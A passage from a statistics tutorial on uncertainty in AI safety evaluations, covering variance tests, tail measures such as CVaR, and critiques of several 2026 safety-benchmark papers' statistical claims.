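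The betting interval is the best of the guaranteed methods here. Its upper end is 4.1 points above the t interval's, and some of that difference is unavoidable. Even if the evaluator knew that only scores of 2 and 90 were possible, the Clopper-Pearson interval for five failures in 100 would put the mean between 3.4 and 11.9. With no failures, any valid interval with 2.5% error on each side must reach at least 5.5, because up to 3.6% of prompts could still score 100. Raising the betting cap to three quarters would lower the betting interval's upper end to about 13.7 with five failures and 6.7 with none, but the evaluator would have to choose that cap in advance.

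Guaranteed intervals are less useful for comparing two models. The difference between two scores can run from −100 to 100, twice the range of a single score. Hoeffding's half-width for a paired difference is 27 points with 100 prompts and 61 points with 20. Betting intervals are narrower when most differences are small, but they must still allow for severe failures by either model. A reasonable approach is to report a studentized or skewness-adjusted interval for the difference, and a betting interval for each model's own mean. A very wide betting interval shows readers how much the comparison depends on the sample having captured the tail.

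### Evaluations with 11 and 16 prompts

Some recent safety evaluations have bootstrapped far fewer than 100 prompts. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, measures how clearly a model's activations separate harmful requests from similar harmless ones, using the distance between the two group averages in standard deviations. A value above 3.5 counts as a pass. Messenger applied this measure to 14 models and three safety concepts, with 16 pairs of prompts for each concept.

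The 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples had a median width of 3.36, almost as large as the pass threshold. Of the 42 intervals, 26 crossed the threshold, so for most combinations of model and concept, a different set of 16 pairs could plausibly have changed the verdict. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the percentile method tends to understate uncertainty in samples this small.

Messenger argues that the original estimates are biased upward, because the method finds the direction that best separates the particular pairs in the sample. One model's estimate for harmful content was 8.37, above its entire interval of 3.64 to 7.95, but two other models had estimates below their intervals. Upward bias also wouldn't normally put an estimate above its interval. As Hesterberg explains, resampling tends to add an estimator's bias a second time, which would push the resampled values above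 the original estimate. The estimates and the resamples may therefore differ in some other way, so correcting every estimate downward would be premature.

In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also scored models by their internal activations, using 11 safe prompts, 11 harmful prompts and 11 jailbreak attempts. They tested whether the scores rank 18 models in the same order as attack success rates do. For the six models in the Gemma family, the rank correlation was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 1.00. A bootstrap resample of six models contains only about four different models on average, so the wide interval is unsurprising.

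Huang and colleagues resampled models rather than prompts. That suits their question of how well the two measures agree across models, but it doesn't show how much one model's score would change with 11 other prompts. They checked this separately for one reference model, where five prompt configurations gave similar internal directions. Ranking two models by their scores would require resampling the prompts, and 11 per set is very few for that.

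Adding prompts reduces sampling error but doesn't correct scoring errors. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, used 500 examples for each combination of model, task and prompt wording. On one science test, asking models to reason step by step appeared to cut their accuracy by 72% to 88%, and the paired bootstrap intervals for the drop all excluded zero. Almost all of the drop was a scoring error, because the scoring software checked only the first character of each response, which was now usually the start of a sentence instead of the answer. Two ways of correcting the scoring recovered 94% and 103% of the lost accuracy on average. The bootstrap resamples the scores the judge assigned, so a narrow interval isn't evidence that those scores are correct.

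## Comparing how much two models vary

A claim that one model is more consistent than another is about the spread of their scores, not their averages. Spread is harder to estimate from a small sample because extreme scores affect it even more than they affect an average. "Consistent" can also refer to several different quantities.

### Four kinds of variation

| Variation across | Estimand | What limits the precision |
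|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Variance of the expected score over the prompt population | Number of prompts |
| Rewordings | Variance among rewordings of one request, averaged over requests | Number of requests, and rewordings of each |
| Repeated answers | Variance among answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts | Number of prompts, and answers to each |
| System prompts | Variance of the average score over possible system prompts | Number of system prompts |

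A model that scores 0 on half of all requests and 100 on the other half, however people word them, varies as much as possible across prompts but not at all across rewordings. An ordinary evaluation with one answer per prompt mixes the first three kinds of variation, because each score depends on the request, its wording and which answer the model happened to give.

A model's scores can vary widely when its instruction is reworded. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, asked seven models whether images and text were unsafe, using 15 wordings of the same instruction. For a single input, the standard deviation of a model's probability of "unsafe" across wordings averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. The models were acting as judges, so an evaluator who used one with a single wording could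 mistake the judge's sensitivity to wording for variation in the model under test.

### The sampling error of a variance

The sample variance $s^2$ is roughly an average of squared deviations, $(X-\mu)^2$. These have a variance of $E[(X-\mu)^4] - \sigma^4$, which equals $\sigma^4(\kappa + 2)$, where $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis. For $n$ independent scores, the exact result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s^2) = \sigma^4\left(\frac{2}{n-1} + \frac{\kappa}{n}\right)$$

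With 50 scores from a normal distribution, the standard error of $s^2$ is about 20% of the true variance. With 50 scores from a distribution whose excess kurtosis is 20, it is about 66%. Reducing the standard error to 10% takes about 200 scores in the normal case and 2,200 in the heavy-tailed case. Model A in the invented example has an excess kurtosis of 15, so its standard error with 20 prompts is 93% of the variance.

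The textbook interval for a variance uses the chi-square distribution and runs from $(n-1)s^2/\chi^2_{0.975}$ to $(n-1)s^2/\chi^2_{0.025}$. The F test compares the ratio $s_A^2/s_B^2$ with the F distribution. Both assume normal data, so they leave out the term with $\kappa$. In large samples, the true standard error is $\sqrt{1 + \kappa/2}$ times the value they use. With $\kappa = 20$ that factor is 3.3, and the 95% interval covers the true variance only about 45% of the time. When two models with this $\kappa$ have equal variances, the F test rejects about 55% of the time.

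More prompts don't help, because the assumed error and the true error shrink at the same rate. Bonett (2005), in *Robust confidence interval for a residual standard deviation*, makes this point about the classic interval for the spread of regression errors. Gastwirth, Gel and Miao (2010), in *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances on Statistical Theory*, recount that George Box showed in 1953 that Bartlett's test, which is related to the F test but compares several groups, performs badly on data that aren't normal. Box thought Bartlett's test was more useful as a test of normality.

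### Tests that tolerate heavier tails

Howard Levene's test from 1960 turns a question about spread into one about averages. It replaces each score with its absolute distance from the model's mean, then compares the average distances with an ordinary test of means. Brown and Forsythe's version from 1974 uses the median instead:

$$z_{A,i} = |x_{A,i} - \mathrm{median}(x_A)|$$

Gastwirth and colleagues recommend the median version, though it can reject too rarely with 10 or fewer scores per group. A bootstrap version has more power in such small samples.

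A studentized permutation test works directly with the variances. It divides their difference by an estimated standard error,

$$S = \frac{s_A^2 - s_B^2}{\sqrt{v_A/n_A + v_B/n_B}}$$

where $v$ is the sample's average fourth-power deviation minus $s^4$, and recomputes $S$ after every shuffle of the labels. Chung and Romano show that their guarantee for means also applies to variances.

The table treats the invented scores of models A and B as coming from two separate sets of twenty prompts.

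| Test | Null hypothesis | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| F | Equal variances, normal data | 0 |
| Levene, from the mean | Equal average distance from the mean | 0.04 |
| Brown-Forsythe | Equal average distance from the median | 0.32 |
| Permutation, not studentized | Identical distributions | 0.00000000001 |
| Permutation, studentized | Equal variances | Above 0.4 |

The unstudentized permutation test correctly detects a difference between the distributions, since one is mostly 2s and the other mostly 6s, but that difference isn't evidence about the variances. All of A's spread comes from one response, so the two large p-values reflect the evidence about spread much better.

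The Brown-Forsythe test compares two models' average distances from their medians, which can be equal even when their variances differ. Over the whole prompt population, model A has an average distance of 4.4 points and a standard deviation of 19.2. A model that scores 2 on half of all prompts and 10.8 on the other half has the same average distance, but its standard deviation is 4.4. The Brown-Forsythe test isn't designed to distinguish these two models.

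### Intervals for a variance and for a ratio

Douglas Bonett's 2006 interval works on the logarithm of the variance and estimates the kurtosis from the data:

$$c\,s^2 \exp\left(\pm 1.96\,c\,\sqrt{\frac{\hat\gamma - (n-3)/n}{n-1}}\right), \qquad c = \frac{n}{n-1.96}$$

Here $\hat\gamma$ is the estimated kurtosis (excess kurtosis plus 3), measured around a slightly trimmed mean. With 50 scores and an estimated kurtosis of 9, the interval runs from 0.46 to 2.38 times $s^2$, whereas the chi-square interval would run from 0.70 to 1.55 times $s^2$.

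Minitab's *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test* reports simulations of Bonett's interval. For normal data, the interval's coverage was close to 95% with as few as 20 observations. For exponential data, it was 88% with 20 observations, 90% with 50 and 93% with 300. Minitab advises at least 200 observations when tails are heavy.

Even that advice may be too optimistic for safety scores, because no distribution in those simulations had an excess kurtosis above 6. Samples from model A with no failures have zero variance, so Bonett's interval can cover A's true variance in at most 64% of samples of 20 and 92% of samples of 50.

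To compare how much two models vary, an evaluator needs an interval for the ratio of their standard deviations. Banga and Fox (2013), in *Bonett's Method*, found a mistake in Bonett's version of this interval, which pools the two samples to estimate the kurtosis in a way that is correct only if the variances are equal. When one standard deviation was four times the other and each group had 100 observations, the supposed 95% interval contained the true ratio 99.4% of the time. Their correction tests each possible ratio $\rho$, multiplying the second sample by $\rho$ before estimating the kurtosis. The corrected interval contains every ratio that the test doesn't reject.

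| Populations | Sample sizes | Coverage, corrected Bonett | Coverage, Brown-Forsythe | Infinitely wide Brown-Forsythe intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | 10 and 10 | 96.3% | 96.4% | 0.2% |
| Both exponential | 10 and 10 | 94.7% | 95.0% | 9.1% |
| Both lognormal | 10 and 10 | 92.3% | 95.5% | 23.0% |
| Both lognormal | 50 and 50 | 95.5% | 96.0% | 0.2% |
| Normal and Laplace | 30 and 10 | 91.2% | 91.4% | None reported |
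| Normal and Laplace | 50 and 50 | 93.5% | 88.9% | None reported |

The corrected interval is the better default, but it assumes equal kurtosis. Its coverage was lowest when the smaller sample came from the heavier-tailed population (the Laplace distribution in the table). The Brown-Forsythe interval covered the true ratio less often with 50 observations from each of these two populations than with 10. This is probably because it estimates a ratio of average distances rather than of standard deviations, and more data narrows the interval around that different ratio.

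A bootstrap interval is computed by resampling the prompts with replacement and recalculating $\ln(s_A^2/s_B^2)$ each time. This method doesn't require equal kurtosis, but the resamples can't include extreme scores that are missing from the original sample. According to freerangestats.info's *Actual coverage of confidence intervals for standard deviation* (2016), a 95% bootstrap interval for the standard deviation of real weekly incomes needed a sample of about 20,000 to be reliable. With model A's twenty scores, 36% of resamples would have zero variance.

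Romano and Wolf's *Explicit Nonparametric Confidence Intervals for the Variance with Guaranteed Coverage* gives an interval whose coverage holds at every sample size for a wide class of distributions. On a scale from 0 to 100, such guarantees require wide intervals. Since up to 13.9% of prompts could still score 100, any valid one-sided 95% upper limit on model B's standard deviation must be at least 32.5 points. The data therefore can't rule out that B, which looked perfectly steady, varies more than A appeared to.

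### Robust measures of spread

Some evaluators report the interquartile range, which is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, or the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. A few extreme scores hardly affect either. Both are zero for model A, and both would stay at zero if it scored 90 on four of the twenty prompts instead of one. They measure how much ordinary responses vary and don't reflect rare failures.

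The average distance from the median is a compromise, because it uses every score without squaring the distances. For model A it is 4.4 points, all from the one failure. Bonett and Seier (2003), in *Confidence Intervals for Mean Absolute Deviations*, derive intervals for it that work well in small samples when the data are moderately non-normal, but model A's scores are much further from normal than that.

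### When both models answer the same prompts

The F test, the Brown-Forsythe test and the intervals for a ratio all assume that the two sets of scores are independent. For a paired comparison, Edwin Pitman and W. A. Morgan published a neat alternative in 1939, based on the identity

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_A + X_B,\ X_A - X_B) = \mathrm{Var}(X_A) - \mathrm{Var}(X_B)$$

The two variances are equal exactly when the sums and differences of the models' scores on each prompt are uncorrelated, so the evaluator can test that correlation. Heavy tails distort the usual correlation test, as they do the F test. It is safer to run a paired test on $z_{A,i} - z_{B,i}$, where $z$ is the distance of a model's score on prompt $i$ from that model's median, or to bootstrap the log ratio by resampling whole prompts. On the twenty prompts, the difference in distance is 0 for nineteen and 88 for one, and a paired t-test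 gives p = 0.33.

Pairing scores by prompt helps less when comparing variances than when comparing averages. If two models have normal scores with equal variances and a correlation of $r$ across prompts, pairing multiplies the standard error of the log variance ratio by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and that of the mean difference by $\sqrt{1-r}$. With $r = 0.8$, pairing reduces the first standard error by 40% and the second by 55%.

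### Scores that tie the variance to the mean

For pass/fail scores, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate. Failure rates of 2% and 10% therefore give variances of about 0.020 and 0.090. Because the failure rate determines the variance, the first model's lower variance adds no information about its consistency, and reporting that it is steadier as well as safer repeats the same finding.

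The average also limits the variance of graded scores with a maximum, but more loosely. On a scale from 0 to 100, a model with an average of $\mu$ can't have a variance above $\mu(100-\mu)$. An average of 6 limits the standard deviation to 23.7, while an average of 50 allows up to 50. Safer models will therefore tend to look steadier even if nothing else about them differs.

The link may also explain some of the association Weng and colleagues found, in which models more often misclassify the inputs whose scores vary most across wordings. A probability that averages 0.5 has the most room to vary, and inputs near 0.5 are also the hardest to classify. Consistent with this, simpler measures of the model's uncertainty were usually better than variation across wordings at identifying inputs to leave unclassified.

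Repeated answers to the same prompt add information that the overall failure rate doesn't give. A failure rate of 10% could mean that the model always fails on 10% of prompts, or that it fails 10% of the time on every prompt. The overall variance is 0.09 in both cases, but the average variance among answers to one prompt is 0 in the first and 0.09 in the second. Dividing this within-prompt variance by the overall variance, $p(1-p)$ for a failure rate $p$, gives a number from 0 to 1. This number depends less on the failure rate, so it is fairer for comparing the consistency of two models.

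### A range over three system prompts

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested whether AI agents make forbidden tool calls, such as looking up private patient records. They gave six models 42 jailbreak scenarios under three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to check that each request was authorized, and one encouraged it to use tools. The table gives the share of safe runs, meaning those without a forbidden call. The sixth column gives the odds, which are the share of safe runs divided by the share of unsafe ones.

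| Model | Neutral | Safety | Tool use | Range (points) | Highest odds ÷ lowest | Range if the model used any tool (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 21 | 6.7 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 29 | 3.8 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 33 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 39 | 5.3 | 4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 45 | 8.5 | 4 |
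| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 57 | 14.2 | 4 |

Cartagena and Teixeira infer from ranges of 21 points for Claude and 57 for GPT-5.2 that Claude's safety is "largely training-intrinsic" and that much of GPT-5.2's depends on the prompt. The difference between the ranges is real for these three system prompts. Each cell had about 756 runs, or 18 per scenario. Even if each scenario's 18 runs were counted as a single observation, the 36-point difference would be about three standard errors.

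The evidence about system prompts in general is much weaker, because the sample contains only three. The standard deviation of the three rates is 10.8 points for Claude and 29.5 for GPT-5.2. If the system prompts were a random sample and the rates were normally distributed, an F test would give p = 0.24. But two of the system prompts were deliberately written to push in opposite directions, so the sample isn't random. Adding conditions can widen a range but never narrow it. With normal data, the range averages 1.7 standard deviations for three conditions and 3.1 for ten, so ranges from studies with different numbers of system prompts aren't comparable.

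The ranking by range also depends on the scale. Claude started at 80% and could gain at most 20 points, while GPT-5.2 started at 31%. Claude is more sensitive to the system prompt than three of the other five models when measured by odds ratio. Cartagena and Teixeira's effect size, Cohen's h, is 0.62 for both Claude and DeepSeek. GPT-5.2 is the most sensitive on all of these scales, so its place at the top of the ranking is well supported.

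Much of Claude's high score comes from the 74% of neutral runs in which it used no tools. Among runs with at least one tool call, Claude has the widest range of the six models. This undermines the claim that a narrow range reflects something intrinsic to the model. It isn't good evidence that Claude is the least steady, though, because its 33% under the safety prompt has an interval from 21% to 47%.

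### Variance across templates, example by example

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, compared ways of training models to give the same answer however people phrase a question. The tests covered language tasks rather than safety, but the statistics carry over. Each of 11 datasets had 5 to 15 templates, which are alternative phrasings of the task. For example $i$ with scores $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{ik}$ under $k$ templates, the variance is

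$$v_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(s_{il} - \bar s_i)^2$$

Comparing only the average score of each template would have missed much of this variation. Sadrieh measured the gap between the best and worst template for each example, and then the gap between the best and worst template averages. The gap between template averages was 54% smaller on average, because different templates suited different examples. The ranges in *Mind the GAP* are also gaps between averages, so they could hide scenarios on which a system prompt made a model less safe.

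To compare two training methods, Sadrieh computed $v_i$ for both on every example and took the difference. Sadrieh then ran a paired bootstrap, resampling examples within each dataset 9,999 times and averaging the differences across datasets. One method counted as steadier if the lower end of a one-sided interval, at a significance level of 0.005 to allow for multiple comparisons, was above zero.

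This is statistically much easier than comparing variances across prompts, because each example supplies its own variance, $v_i$. The comparison is between two averages, so the intervals for a mean difference apply. With scores from 0 to 1, $v_i$ can't exceed 0.25, which limits the influence of any single example. A safety evaluator with 100 requests and ten rewordings of each could use the same method and would have 100 independent observations.

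The bootstrap keeps the templates fixed, so the results apply only to those phrasings. With five templates, dividing by $k$ instead of $k-1$ also makes the variance 20% too small if the templates represent a wider set. This affects both methods equally, but it makes datasets with different numbers of templates harder to compare.

Sadrieh noticed that a model that is wrong under every template has zero variance and so looks stable, and therefore excluded examples that the model never solves under any template from the main measure. The safety equivalent of such a model is one that complies with a harmful request however people phrase it. The measure still includes examples that the model always gets right, so higher accuracy alone can make a model look more stable.

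Two new training methods roughly halved this variance in the two smaller models but lost their advantage in the two larger ones. On the small Qwen model, they also gave the best accuracy, which could explain part of the drop in variance. On the small Llama model, accuracy fell, so better accuracy can't explain the lower variance. But lower accuracy can also reduce variance if the model was already wrong on most templates for many examples. Comparing the methods on examples with similar average scores would help separate their effect on variance from their effect on accuracy.

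## Confidence intervals for tail measures

Variance reflects both ordinary fluctuation and severe failures. An evaluator who cares mainly about severe failures can measure them directly with the share of scores above a threshold, a high percentile or the average of the worst scores. These measures depend on the few worst scores, so a sample large enough to estimate an average may be far too small for them.

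### Exceedance probabilities and percentiles

The exceedance probability $P(X > t)$ is the easiest tail measure to estimate. Counting every harm score $X$ above $t$ as a failure turns graded scores into pass/fail scores, so the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals apply. McNemar's test can then compare two models that answer the same prompts. The evaluator has to choose $t$ before seeing the scores, since a threshold picked because it separates two models will exaggerate the difference between them.

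The $p$-quantile $q_p$ is the lowest score such that at least a share $p$ of the prompt population scores at or below it, so the 95th percentile is $q_{0.95}$. A small change in how many prompts score high can change a percentile sharply. If a model scores 90 on 4% of prompts and 2 on the rest, its 95th percentile is 2, but if the share scoring 90 rises to 6%, its 95th percentile is 90.

An interval for a quantile needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Sort the scores from the highest, $y_1$, to the lowest, $y_n$, and let $K$ be the number of scores above the true quantile. Each independent score is above it with probability $1-p$, so $K$ follows a binomial distribution. The score $y_a$ is above the quantile if $K$ is at least $a$, and $y_b$ is at or below it if $K$ is at most $b-1$. Therefore

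$$P(y_b \le q_p \le y_a) = \sum_{k=a}^{b-1}\binom{n}{k}(1-p)^k p^{n-k}$$

With 100 prompts, the interval from the tenth-highest score to the highest covers the 95th percentile 96.6% of the time. Tied scores can only raise the coverage.

The highest score in a sample falls below the quantile only if $K = 0$, which has probability $p^n$. For the highest score to be a 95% upper bound, $p^n$ must be at most 0.05, which takes 59 prompts for the 95th percentile, 299 for the 99th and 2,995 for the 99.9th. With 20 prompts, the highest score is an upper bound for the 95th percentile with only 64% confidence. With fewer than 59 prompts, the only 95% upper bound for the 95th percentile is the top of the scale, unless the evaluator assumes something about the distribution.

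### CVaR from a handful of prompts

CVaR adds the severity that a percentile leaves out. For the worst share $\alpha$ of prompts, a definition that also handles ties is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_t\left\{t + \frac{E[\max(X - t,\,0)]}{\alpha}\right\}$$

The minimum is at $t = q_{1-\alpha}$, and its value is the average score over the worst share $\alpha$. For the model that scores 90 on 4% of prompts, the CVaR over the worst 5% is $(4 \times 90 + 1 \times 2)/5 = 72.4$.

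The worst 5% amounts to one prompt in 20, five in 100 and 45 in 901. The standard error of a sample CVaR depends on this small number, $n\alpha$:

$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_T^2 + (1-\alpha)(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - q_{1-\alpha})^2}{n\alpha}}$$

Here $s_T^2$ is the variance of the scores within the tail. If the tail scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and their average is 20 points above the 95th percentile, the standard error is about 12 points with 100 prompts and 4 with 901. The formula is unreliable when $n\alpha$ is only one or two.

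A sample CVaR is also too low on average. Suppose model A scores 90 on 5% of the population and 2 on the rest, so that its true CVaR is 90. A sample of 100 with three failures has a CVaR of 54.8, but a sample with eight has a CVaR of 90, so samples with too many failures don't offset those with too few. The average estimate is 58 with 20 prompts, 75 with 100 and 85 with 901.

The bootstrap works poorly for CVaR in small samples. With twenty prompts, the CVaR of a resample is its highest score. In the invented data set, A's highest score is 90 in 64% of resamples and 2 in the rest, so the 95% interval for A's CVaR runs from 2 to 90, the whole range of A's scores. The paired interval for A's CVaR minus B's runs from −4 to 84. Resampling also cannot produce a CVaR above the highest score in the sample.

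### Guaranteed limits on CVaR

If the scores have a maximum, an evaluator can calculate an upper limit that is valid for any sample size. David Brown published one in 2007 for continuous scores between $a$ and $b$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le \widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha n}}$$

For a 95% limit on the worst 5%, the added margin is wider than the whole scale until the sample has 410 prompts.

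In 2019, Philip Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller published an alternative that uses a band containing the whole distribution of scores with probability $1-\delta$. The upper limit is the tail mean of the worst distribution inside this band, in which a share $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the population has moved from the lowest scores to the maximum. If $\epsilon$ is at least $\alpha$, the entire tail could score the maximum, so the limit is the top of the scale. For the worst 5% at 95% confidence, this happens with fewer than 600 prompts.

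A better method uses the fact that CVaR is a minimum over $t$, so any fixed $t$ gives a value at least as high. The evaluator can choose $t$ in advance, calculate an upper confidence limit $U$ for the mean of $\max(X-t, 0)$, and report $t + U/\alpha$ as an upper confidence limit for CVaR. A betting interval works well for $U$.

The table shows one-sided 95% upper limits on a scale from 0 to 100 when every score is very close to 6. In the fourth column, $t = 6$ and the gambler can lose at most half the money on any single score. No valid method can give a limit below the one in the last column, because prompts that the sample missed could score 100.

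| Prompts | Thomas and Learned-Miller | Brown | Fixed $t$ with betting | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61.5 |
| 901 | 82.7 | 73.4 | 18.4 | 12.2 |
| 5,000 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

The guess for $t$ in the fixed-$t$ method doesn't have to be perfect. With 901 prompts, $t = 10$ would give a limit of about 22. But if every response in a 100-prompt test scored 6, even the best possible method could guarantee only that the worst 5% average no more than about 61.

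### Eleven models on 901 prompts

SHARP is one of the few safety evaluations that use CVaR as their main measure, and its sample of 901 prompts is large enough for the bootstrap to be reasonable. Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times, using the same resamples for every model. The table gives their results on the log-risk scale. For the average rank, they ranked the eleven models on each prompt, with 1 as the safest.

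| Model | Mean | CVaR, worst 5% (95% interval) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 (1.31 to 2.00) | 4.13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 (3.15 to 3.83) | 4.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 (3.30 to 4.25) | 5.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 (3.48 to 4.27) | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 3.90 (3.34 to 4.67) | 5.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 (4.07 to 4.94) | 5.80 |
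| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 (4.95 to 5.61) | 6.39 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 (5.11 to 6.49) | 6.62 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 (5.28 to 6.88) | 6.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 (6.65 to 9.33) | 7.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 (6.89 to 10.17) | 8.27 |

The 95% interval for the difference in CVaR excluded zero for 44 of the 55 pairs. The paper lists six of the eleven unresolved pairs. Treating the models' separate intervals as independent also gives eleven and suggests which the other five are. On that basis, the unresolved pairs are the six among Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B; the three among gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-Chat and Mistral Large; the two Llama models; and Qwen3-235B with GPT-4o.

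This shortcut works because pairing hardly narrows the intervals here. For the six listed pairs, the widths of the paired intervals imply correlations of only −0.05 to 0.21 between the two models' CVaR estimates. Models seem to give their worst responses to different prompts.

Abhishek and colleagues also ran Wilcoxon signed-rank tests on the same scores, using Holm's method to correct for the number of tests. Even with this correction, which the CVaR comparisons lacked, the tests separated 48 pairs, so at least four pairs differ on the Wilcoxon test but not on CVaR. The Wilcoxon test uses all 901 differences and mostly reflects ordinary prompts, whereas the CVaR comparison depends on about 45 prompts per model. Mistral Large has a better average rank than DeepSeek-Chat but a higher mean and CVaR, so it may be slightly safer on a typical prompt and slightly more harmful on its worst ones.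 A difference found only by the Wilcoxon test is therefore not good evidence about severe failures.

The paper illustrates the value of CVaR with a "decision flip" between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, which have nearly the same mean but, according to the text, rank in a different order by CVaR. In the paper's table, however, they rank seventh and eighth on both measures, so their order stays the same. The interval for their difference in CVaR, −0.23 to 1.25, also includes zero. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do change order, and their difference in CVaR is about one standard error if the estimates are independent, so this reversal could easily be chance. SHARP's data therefore don't show that CVaR leads to a different choice of model than the mean does.

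The choice of tail also has little effect on the ranking. Using the worst 10% or 2.5% of prompts instead of the worst 5% swaps only one pair of models.

Abhishek and colleagues suggest accepting only models whose CVaR is below a chosen tolerance, which is a sensible alternative to a full ranking. The estimates are still uncertain, however. If the tolerance is 4, five models have estimates below it, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro have intervals entirely below it.

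The paper also splits the variance of all the scores into a model share of 13.9%, a prompt share of 25.8% and a residual of 60.3%. The residual combines prompts that are hard for particular models, randomness in the answers and errors by the judges, which can't be separated with only one answer per prompt. The model share depends on which models are included, and would shrink without the two Llama models. The shares imply an average correlation of about 0.23 between two models' scores on the same prompts, so pairing scores by prompt would cut the standard error of a difference in means by only about 12%. A separate mixed-effects model in the paper estimated the prompt variance at almost zero, which is hard to reconcile with a 25.8% share and may be a fitting failure.

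The intervals may also be too narrow because some of the 901 prompts come from BBQ, a bias benchmark whose questions are variations on templates and so may form clusters.

### Fitting a curve to the tail

An evaluator may want to estimate failures rarer than any in the sample, such as the 99.9th percentile from 100 prompts. This requires an assumption about how the tail continues. The peaks-over-threshold method takes the scores above a high threshold $u$ and fits a curve to their excesses, $X - u$. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution when $u$ is high enough:

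$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale $\beta$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ sets how heavy the tail is. A positive $\xi$ gives a power law with tail index $1/\xi$, $\xi = 0$ gives an exponential tail $e^{-y/\beta}$, and a negative $\xi$ gives a tail that ends at $u - \beta/\xi$. If $k$ of $n$ scores exceed $u$, the estimates of a more extreme quantile and of the CVaR beyond it are

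$$q_p = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{n(1-p)}{k}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right], \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{1-p} = \frac{q_p + \beta - \xi u}{1-\xi}$$

The CVaR formula requires $\xi$ to be below 1.

As with the tail index, a low threshold risks bias and a high one leaves few scores to fit. A common check is to plot the average excess over $u$ against the threshold $u$. The plot should become a straight line, because the average excess for a generalized Pareto distribution is $(\beta + \xi u)/(1-\xi)$. With ten or twenty scores above the threshold, the plot is usually too noisy to use for choosing a threshold. Reporting the results at several thresholds is safer, since changing the threshold can reverse a conclusion, as it did for the error slopes in ERRORQUAKE.

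Extrapolation magnifies any error in $\xi$, whose standard error is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt k$. Suppose an evaluator fits the top ten of 100 scores and gets $\xi = 0$, with a standard error of 0.32. The estimated 99.9th percentile is then $u + 4.6\beta$, but it would be $u + 2.5\beta$ with $\xi = -0.3$ and $u + 9.9\beta$ with $\xi = 0.3$. Both values of $\xi$ are within one standard error of the estimate, yet the excesses over $u$ that they give differ by a factor of four.

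The method works better for scores with a smooth tail than for scores from a five-point rubric, as does Müller's test, which uses the same distribution. If the scale has a maximum, the evaluator should also check that the fitted tail doesn't extend past it.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated a related kind of tail and checked the results against much larger sets of prompts. They started from the probability $p$ that a given prompt produces a specified harmful output, which can be informative even when the model has never produced that output in testing.

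They convert each probability into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that its tail is exponential, so that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it to $Q(n)$, the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds:

$$\log P(\psi_i > \psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. In an invented example, the fitted value of $p$ is one in a million for the worst of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. $-\log p$ therefore falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 2/3. Two more tenfold increases reduce it to 4.1, so the forecast probability for the worst of 100,000 prompts is 1.7%.

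For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model without safety training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give one fixed harmful sentence in reply. Using at most 1,000 prompts, they then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their forecasts, which were fitted to only the ten highest scores, had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the scores.

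The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. The higher rate in the paper's introduction, 86%, applies only to forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error, because they make a model look safer than it is.

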